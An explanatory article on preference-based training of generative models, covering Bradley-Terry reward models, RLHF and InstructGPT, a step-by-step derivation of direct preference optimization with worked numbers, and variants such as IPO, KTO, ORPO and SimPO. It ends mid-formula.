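# Preference-based training methods for aligning generative models with human judgments

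## Generative models, human comparisons and reward models

Preference-based training adjusts a generative model using comparisons, in which a person or a program picks the better of two outputs for the same request. Training then raises the probability of outputs like the winner and lowers that of outputs like the loser. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Makers of image and video generators have since adapted the idea.

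### Generators and imitation

A generative model, or generator, is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x, and using the model means drawing a sample from that distribution. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a number of steps, so different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. With both kinds of model, a single prompt has many possible outputs, and their quality varies widely.

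Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues a prompt, which is not quite the same as answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. The output starts with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about governors, executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had RLHF and other training after pretraining, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

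The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or select good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as before, minimizing −log π(y | x) for each prompt x and example answer y. By imitating these answers, the model learns the question-and-answer format. The later stages build on SFT.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and described weaknesses of imitation. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to give probability to every example answer, including the bad ones. Lambert observes that SFT supplies only a specific response to learn, while preference training also supplies responses to avoid.

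### Comparing instead of writing or scoring

People who could not write an excellent summary can often tell which of two summaries is better. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relies on this ability to recognize good behavior without being able to demonstrate it. The paper gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body, whose correct movements a person would struggle to demonstrate.

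Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may be sure one answer is safer than another without having any idea whether it deserves a score of 7.3 or 8.1. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of data with a program in place of the person, which removed human inconsistency. On simulated-robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage. The main reason to use comparisons therefore seems to be that people find them easier to give.

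People can disagree about which output is better even when comparing is easy. In the Reddit project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of the comparisons they checked, although they had written the criteria themselves.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The judge can be a person, a reward model (explained below) or another AI model instructed to compare the outputs. In a text example from Lambert, someone writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells them to practice the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and one or two points to get across, and then encourages rest. If the judge prefers the second reply, it is marked as chosen and the first as rejected.

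Suppose an image model produces two pictures for the prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue book". One shows exactly that, in flat light. The other is prettier, but the cup is blue and the book is red. A judge who cares most about matching the prompt marks the first picture as chosen.

A preference pair records which response a person chose, but not why. If the chosen reply was both warmer and longer, the pair doesn't show whether the person preferred its tone or its length. Only many more pairs can separate the two explanations.

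### From comparisons to scores

To turn a pile of verdicts into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. Each output has a hidden score r, and the chance that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

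If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 2, the gap is 1 and A's win probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the judge should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

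Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, so the zero point is arbitrary. Zhao shows that it is arbitrary for each prompt separately, because adding any constant to the scores of all outputs for one prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. A raw score of 5 therefore doesn't prove that an answer is good. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

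The formula simplifies human judgment by ranking all outputs for a prompt on a single scale and treating disagreement as random noise, although people also disagree because they weigh caution against brevity differently. It also implies that judges almost never err when two outputs are far apart on that scale. People do make mistakes on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that either output wins at 95%.

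A reward model is a neural network that supplies the scores. The usual construction starts from a language model and replaces its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the network scores the prompt together with the chosen output and then the prompt together with the rejected output. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

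the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the judge's actual verdict. If the chosen output is already ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and the pull on the score gap is also stronger, 0.73 against 0.27. Training repeats this over the whole set of pairs until the scores reproduce the verdicts reasonably well. Statisticians will recognize logistic regression on score differences.

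The fitted reward model can score outputs that no person has looked at. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and reward, needs far more judgments than people could supply. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

### Why training stays near a reference model

A reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can sample outputs from the generator, score them with the reward model and make the high-scoring ones more probable. But a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those in its training pairs. Christiano and colleagues saw a small example of this problem in the video game Pong. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of the player's training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but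 never scored any, and the same volley repeated endlessly. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the player changed.

Language-model training adds another safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The distance measure is the KL divergence. To compute it, sample outputs from the model in training, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under that model than under the reference model, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The quantity to maximize becomes

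r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

averaged over prompts and sampled outputs, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of departure.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. With this setting, an answer that has become ten times more probable loses only about 0.05 from its score. The log ratio adds up over tokens, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes nearly 14,000 times more probable and loses about 0.19.

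According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. It does not correct a reward model that scores ordinary outputs incorrectly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps both the reference model and the Bradley-Terry formula but trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

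### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Researchers had studied learning from human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled up this approach in 2017. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, in less than an hour using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

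Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Human judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time.

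InstructGPT extended the recipe from one task to nearly anything that customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. They fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs each time.
3. They ran PPO on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model as the only judge.

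The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training batch solved the problem.

Human evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons.

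The contractors who judged InstructGPT were largely the same people whose preferences had been used to train it, which might have biased the results in its favor. However, a separate group that had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The reward models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the unseen contractors and 72.4% for the familiar ones. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The researchers state that they aligned the model to a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

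Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the model's answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics. Most recent innovation has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers still rely on human comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, and for much of what people want from a picture.

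### Training the generator or training its prompts

The InstructGPT researchers also compared their model with GPT-3 given a better prompt. Two of them each spent an hour looking for text to place before the user's instruction, and the team kept the version with the highest reward-model score. The prompt lowered InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71% without any change to GPT-3's parameters. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those rates correspond to gaps of about 1.73 and 0.90. If the formula holds across these comparisons, a couple of hours' work on the prompt closed nearly half the gap between the two models.

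Comparisons can therefore train either the generator or a prompt rewriter, a separate language model that turns the user's request into the prompt the generator receives. Training the generator changes its parameters so that the same prompt leads to better outputs, while training the rewriter leaves the generator frozen. For example, when a user types "a dog on a beach", the rewriter adds a time of day and a camera angle before the prompt goes to an image generator. A judge compares the pictures produced from two rewrites, and the two rewrites become a preference pair for training the rewriter. This method is useful when the generator is too expensive to retrain or when its owner offers access only through a paid interface. It is more limited than training the generator, because a rewriter can only draw out what the frozen generator can already produce.

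## Direct preference optimization, step by step

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh outputs from the generator during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the exact solution to the usual KL-penalized objective to train the generator on preference pairs, much as one would train a classifier. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and most later disputes about DPO concern whether its steps hold for a real model.

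### The best generator for a given reward

The starting point is the RLHF objective. Given a reward function r, find the generator π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here E is the average over training prompts x and outputs y sampled from π, while π_ref and β are the reference model and the price of departure, as before. If π may be any probability distribution whatever, the solution is

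π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy gives each output y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), which is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of this product over every possible output, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

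Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 10, it stays close to the reference, at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

The formula can't be used directly for real text because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and there are too many outputs to compute it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible 100-token outputs.

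### Turning the formula around

DPO gets past this obstacle by solving for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward still contains the incomputable term β log Z(x), but this term depends only on the prompt, which both outputs in a preference pair share. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two outputs' rewards, so the term cancels.

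Write y_w for the chosen output (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The probability that the judge picks y_w becomes

σ(β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))),

where σ is the same logistic function as before. This expression contains no separate reward, only the optimal generator and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown π* with π_θ, the generator in training, whose parameters are θ. They then fitted θ by maximum likelihood, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

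−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. If judges rank several outputs instead of choosing between two, Z(x) cancels in the same way, which gives a loss for rankings.

The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of output y. It is positive when training has made the output more probable and negative when training has made it less probable. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this implicit reward in place of a network's score. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this equivalence.

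Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards in this form does not, in principle, restrict which preferences the method can learn, provided the reference model gives every output some positive probability. If all reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt are grouped together, each group contains exactly one that is an implicit reward of some generator. The proof does not show that a particular neural network can represent that generator.

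### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −42 to the chosen output and −44 to the rejected one. The generator starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled win probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. An update then changes the two log-probabilities as follows.

| Output | Reference log-probability | After the update | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
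|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −44 | −45 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The modelled probability that the chosen output wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

The loss began at 0.693 even though the chosen output was already about 7.4 times more probable than the rejected one. A preference that the reference model already had does not reduce the DPO loss, because the loss measures only changes relative to that model. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the chosen output's log probability had fallen to −43 and the rejected one's to −48, the loss would again be 0.554. In practice, DPO often does lower the probability of chosen outputs.

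### Which pairs pull hardest

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the bracket makes the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight. As Zhao notes, it equals one minus the modelled probability of the judge's actual verdict.

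Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In the example above, the weight drops to 0.426 after the update. A pair that the implicit reward orders correctly with a margin of 2 has a weight of only 0.12, while one that it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.88. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs whose rejected output has the higher implicit reward, whether they are hard cases worth learning or labelling mistakes.

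Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. On Reddit summarization, it produced long runs of the word "when". Training can keep lowering the log-probability of a rejected output without limit, but DPO's weight makes the updates smaller once a pair is in the right order.

An output may be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a gradient step makes such an output more probable overall if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, and less probable if it wins fewer. A good answer that wins 70% of the time can therefore lose probability when the implicit rewards predict 80%. The theorem assumes that training can adjust each output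 separately. In a real network, outputs share parameters, and Kim and colleagues observed that training on a single pair also raised the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one.

If each pair in a dataset has only one verdict and each output appears in only one pair, the chosen output's observed win rate is 100%. The logistic function never reaches 1, so training can always lower the loss by widening the margin.

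### Running the algorithm

To run DPO, a developer needs:

- a starting model, usually one that has already had SFT;
- a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model;
- a dataset of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected output;
- a value for β, for which Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization;
- a learning rate, which they raised from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps, with 64 pairs per step;
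- a number of passes over the data, or a rule for stopping.

Each step computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under the model being trained and the reference model, then the loss and its gradient. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training begins.

The derivation best fits pairs sampled from the reference model, but developers often want to reuse public datasets whose outputs came from another model. If the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen outputs and using the result as the reference. This makes the reference model more likely to produce outputs like those in the dataset.

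"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" gives no formula for the number of passes over the training data. In its dialogue experiment, the win rate dipped slightly late in training, and the paper raises over-optimization as a possible cause. Using the training loss alone to decide when to stop is risky, since the loss can keep falling after the outputs have stopped improving.

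### What β controls

In the DPO loss, β multiplies the log ratios, and its effect there is easy to get backwards.

Suppose judges prefer one output to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. To match that rate, the two log ratios must differ by 1/β. At β = 0.1 the difference is 10, so the odds between the two outputs must shift by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.5 the difference is 2 and the factor is 7.4. A larger β therefore lets the generator fit the same preferences with a smaller change in its probabilities. In the worked example, the same changes in log-probability would have given a margin of 1.5, a win probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20 at β = 0.5.

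As in RLHF, a smaller β therefore lets the generator depart further from the reference model. However, β controls this departure less tightly in DPO. PPO applies the penalty to outputs the generator is currently producing, whereas DPO measures log ratios only on the outputs in its dataset, so β does not directly constrain anything else the generator might write.

### The experiments of 2023

The original experiments are now of mostly historical interest. They used models of up to 6 billion parameters on three tasks.

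In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and its scores served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, giving 150,000 pairs. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, they plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, ahead even of a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

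For summarization, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The preference pairs were the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. It preferred DPO's in about 61% of cases and PPO's in 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the outputs are). PPO's results worsened much more as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

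Because an AI judge's choices may differ from people's, the team also asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. In 272 responses, people preferred DPO 58% of the time. Which method GPT-4 favored in the same comparison depended on its prompt. It chose DPO 47% of the time when instructed only to pick the summary that best covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the instructions also called for concision.

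The dialogue task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preference labels. The generator was Pythia-2.8B, first fine-tuned on the chosen replies. GPT-4 compared its answers with the human-preferred replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those replies. It did about as well as, or better than, generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. The comparison with PPO is weak on this task because the team found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base Pythia model. They instead treated the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

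Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute PPO's worse performance than DPO on the sentiment task to a weak reward model, trained from GPT-2-large for only three passes over the data. That could explain the runs with a learned reward, but not why DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true classifier scores. In those runs, PPO must have fallen short of the optimum of its objective. Shi and colleagues also point to later experiments on Llama and Tulu 2 models in which RLHF with a good reward signal beat DPO. The 2023 results are good evidence that DPO could match the PPO implementations of its day on small models, but they don't establish that it is generally the better method.

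### When DPO and reward-model training agree

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimizing the same objective as RLHF. Both methods arrive at π* only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly, the pairs cover the relevant outputs, and the generator can represent π*. They also need enough data and training that finds the minimum of the loss.

Ordinary reward-model training also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so a failure of that assumption damages both methods. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of explicit or implicit scores can reproduce their preferences.

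Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on a hidden condition, that the RLHF optimum gives the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected output too strongly. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the optimum shifts the difference in log-probability by 10 in favor of the chosen output. If the reference model favors the rejected output by 12, the optimum still favors it by 2.

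The objective does have this property, but that doesn't seem to count against the equivalence. The derivation of DPO never requires the chosen output to be more probable than the rejected one, and in the ideal case RLHF and DPO produce the same generator, with the same remaining preference for the rejected output. Yang and colleagues do establish that a falling DPO loss can be misleading. Suppose the chosen output's log-probability rises from −50 to −46 and the rejected output's falls from −44 to −45. The loss drops to 0.474, yet the rejected output is still 2.7 times more probable. Such pairs are probably common, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so a long chosen answer can start out much less probable than a short rejected one.

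The two methods differ more on outputs that the dataset doesn't cover. If there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B, the DPO loss depends only on the odds of A against B. A generator that produces C 99% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that produces it 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that a generator that minimizes the DPO loss can behave arbitrarily on outputs outside the data. The RLHF objective rules out most of these solutions because its penalty applies to whatever the generator produces, including C.

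DPO training starts at the reference model, so it is unlikely to reach the most extreme of these solutions. The more common risk is that a bad answer missing from the data stays as probable as it was before training. Sampling new pairs from the generator during training sometimes helps. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that such pairs improved Llama-3 more than a fixed dataset did, but an initial round of training on them improved Zephyr less.

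### When the generator cannot represent the optimum

The proof that π* is optimal assumes that the probability of every output can vary freely. A neural network doesn't satisfy this assumption, because changing a parameter to favor one answer also changes the probabilities of many others. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the family of models it can fit. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that in this case DPO converges to the implicit reward closest to the true one, where closeness depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of outputs.

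The example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The generator has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than the third.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, and judges prefer the first by a reward gap of 1. DPO can match that gap only by raising θ to about 1/β, which makes the best answer less likely. With β = 10, θ ends near 0.1, the probability of the best answer falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with the correct reward would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 2.02. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second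 answers, DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction.

The outcome depends on which pairs the dataset compares most often, even though the data are unlimited, the judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the reference model gives every answer an equal chance, and the training finds the true minimum. However, the example has only one parameter, while a language model has billions, and the general analysis is accurate only for large β, when the generator stays close to the reference model. The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

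Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss that adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training output. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 39.3% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly after training with this loss, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either type of training. The test doesn't show whether this large improvement came from correcting misspecification or from some other effect of the extra variables.

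RLHF has a similar problem, since its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the generator represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
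| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second case, DPO may still trail RLHF even if it collects fresh pairs during training. An experiment tested the pattern with this version of DPO and GPT-2-large on a safety dataset, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better when the generator was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened by training only its last block and output layer.

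DPO may require more data even when both models can represent everything they need to. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a generator has to choose one token at a time. To reach π*, the generator's probability for each token must reflect the rewards of all the ways the reference model might continue from there, so the token probabilities it must learn can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

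Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only k of d features determine the reward for the first token. With n preference pairs, the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to d/n, while a reward model restricted to using few features achieves an error of order k log(d)/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are 1,000 and about 69. The proof relies heavily on this restriction, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't impose. In their experiments, however, a standard reward model without the restriction also learned the preferences better than DPO when pairs were scarce. They trained GPT-2-large both ways on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs.

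## Other ways to train on the same comparisons

DPO is the most widely adopted method for training on preference pairs, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), but dozens of alternatives exist. Most of them change one part of DPO, such as the shape of the loss, the form of the data or the reference model. The older two-stage method, which fits a reward model first, is also still used. It often produces a better generator than DPO does from the same comparisons, which is surprising because the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack.

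Let h be the log ratio of the chosen output minus that of the rejected output. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βh).

### A finite target for the margin

If every judge prefers the same output, DPO can always lower its loss by increasing h. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses the squared loss

(h − 1/(2β))²,

which is smallest when h equals 1/(2β). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents it as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic. With β = 0.1, the target is 5. In the earlier worked example, one update raised h from 0 to 3, which would lower the IPO loss from 25 to 4. If h had reached 8, the loss would be 9 and the next update would shrink the margin.

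IPO needs the same pairs and the same reference model as DPO. The two losses differ most when judges nearly agree. Suppose many judges compare the same two outputs and β = 0.1. Each loss then has its own best value of h:

| Judges who prefer the winner | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Bradley-Terry converts a win rate near 100% into a very large reward gap, so moving from 90% to 99% changes DPO's target more than moving from 50% to 90%. Most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so the preferred response in each pair has an observed win rate of 100%. IPO's underlying objective replaces the reward with the win probability, which can't exceed 1.

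IPO does not correct for uneven coverage. Gopalan and colleagues ran their three-answer example with 50 comparisons between the second-best and worst answers and five for each of the other two pairs. DPO and IPO both ranked the best answer last. With ten comparisons for each pair, both raised the average reward.

### Single outputs instead of pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can train on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Many products collect these ratings without ever showing the user a second answer. The method is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

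Let s be the log ratio of an output, and let z be an estimate of the generator's current KL divergence from the reference model, which serves as the reference point. The losses are

λ_D (1 − σ(β(s − z))) for an output marked good, and

λ_U (1 − σ(β(z − s))) for an output marked bad.

Training therefore pushes good outputs above z and bad ones below it. The coefficients λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad outputs respectively, so if thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down nine to one, a developer can raise λ_U to compensate.

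KTO gives an output the most weight in training when s is close to z, and less as s moves away from z in either direction. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model has badly out of order, whereas KTO gives almost none to an output marked good that the model has already made very improbable. This helps if the label was a mistake and hurts if the output was a hard but correct example.

A developer can turn a preference pair into KTO data by marking the chosen output good and the rejected one bad. This loses information when both outputs are excellent, because the rejected one is still marked bad. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that KTO's gradient ignores how certain factors depend on the model. Training therefore does not strictly minimize the stated loss, which could in principle interfere with convergence.

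### Doing without the reference model

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into a single stage with no reference model. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives its loss as

−log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x))),

where odds = p / (1 − p). The first term is the usual imitation loss on the chosen output, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. In practice p is the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities, since the probability of a whole answer is so close to zero that its odds would be practically the same number. If the mean is 0.6 for the chosen output and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the comparison term is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. ORPO needs pairs whose chosen outputs are good enough to imitate.

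Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, and it scores each output by its average log-probability per token. The loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the chosen output should lead. Dividing by length matters because a longer text normally has a lower total probability. Suppose a chosen output has a log-probability of −40 and a rejected one −45. The chosen one is ahead in total, but if it has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the averages are −1.0 and −0.9, and SimPO counts the pair as being in the wrong order.

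Dropping the reference model saves memory, but nothing in the loss then keeps the generator near its starting point. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization*, SimPO training must therefore stop before it converges. SimPO is also sensitive to its settings. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Pythia-2.8B on pairs whose two outputs were close in quality. With β = 2, the GPT-4-judged win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 3.2% at γ = 6. On pairs with a wide gap in quality and β = 10, changing γ across the same three values changed the win rate by barely a point.

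They explain this by showing that γ appears in the formula where a length-normalized DPO would have the reference model's own preference between the two outputs. DPO computes that preference for each pair, while SimPO replaces it with one number for the whole dataset. α-DPO is a hybrid of the two methods. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as equivalent to SimPO when α is 0 and to DPO when α is 1.

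*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) introduces Selective-DPO, which uses a reference model much larger than the generator. It applies the DPO loss only to the 40% of tokens that seem to need the most correction, based on the two models' probabilities. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO scored 13.4%. Selective-DPO raised the score to 14.5% with a reference model of the same size and to 22.5% with one of 10 billion parameters. A distillation method that also learned from a 10-billion-parameter model reached 20.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from the larger model rather than the choice of tokens. Dong doesn't name the models, which makes the result hard to check.

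### Preferences that go in circles

All of these losses give each output some kind of score, so they cannot represent circular preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that such preferences often arise when raters hold diverse views.

Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks A first because A wins the most comparisons overall. But a generator that always produced A would lose 60% of comparisons against one that always produced C.

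Nash-style methods treat the problem as a game between two generators. They look for the π that solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

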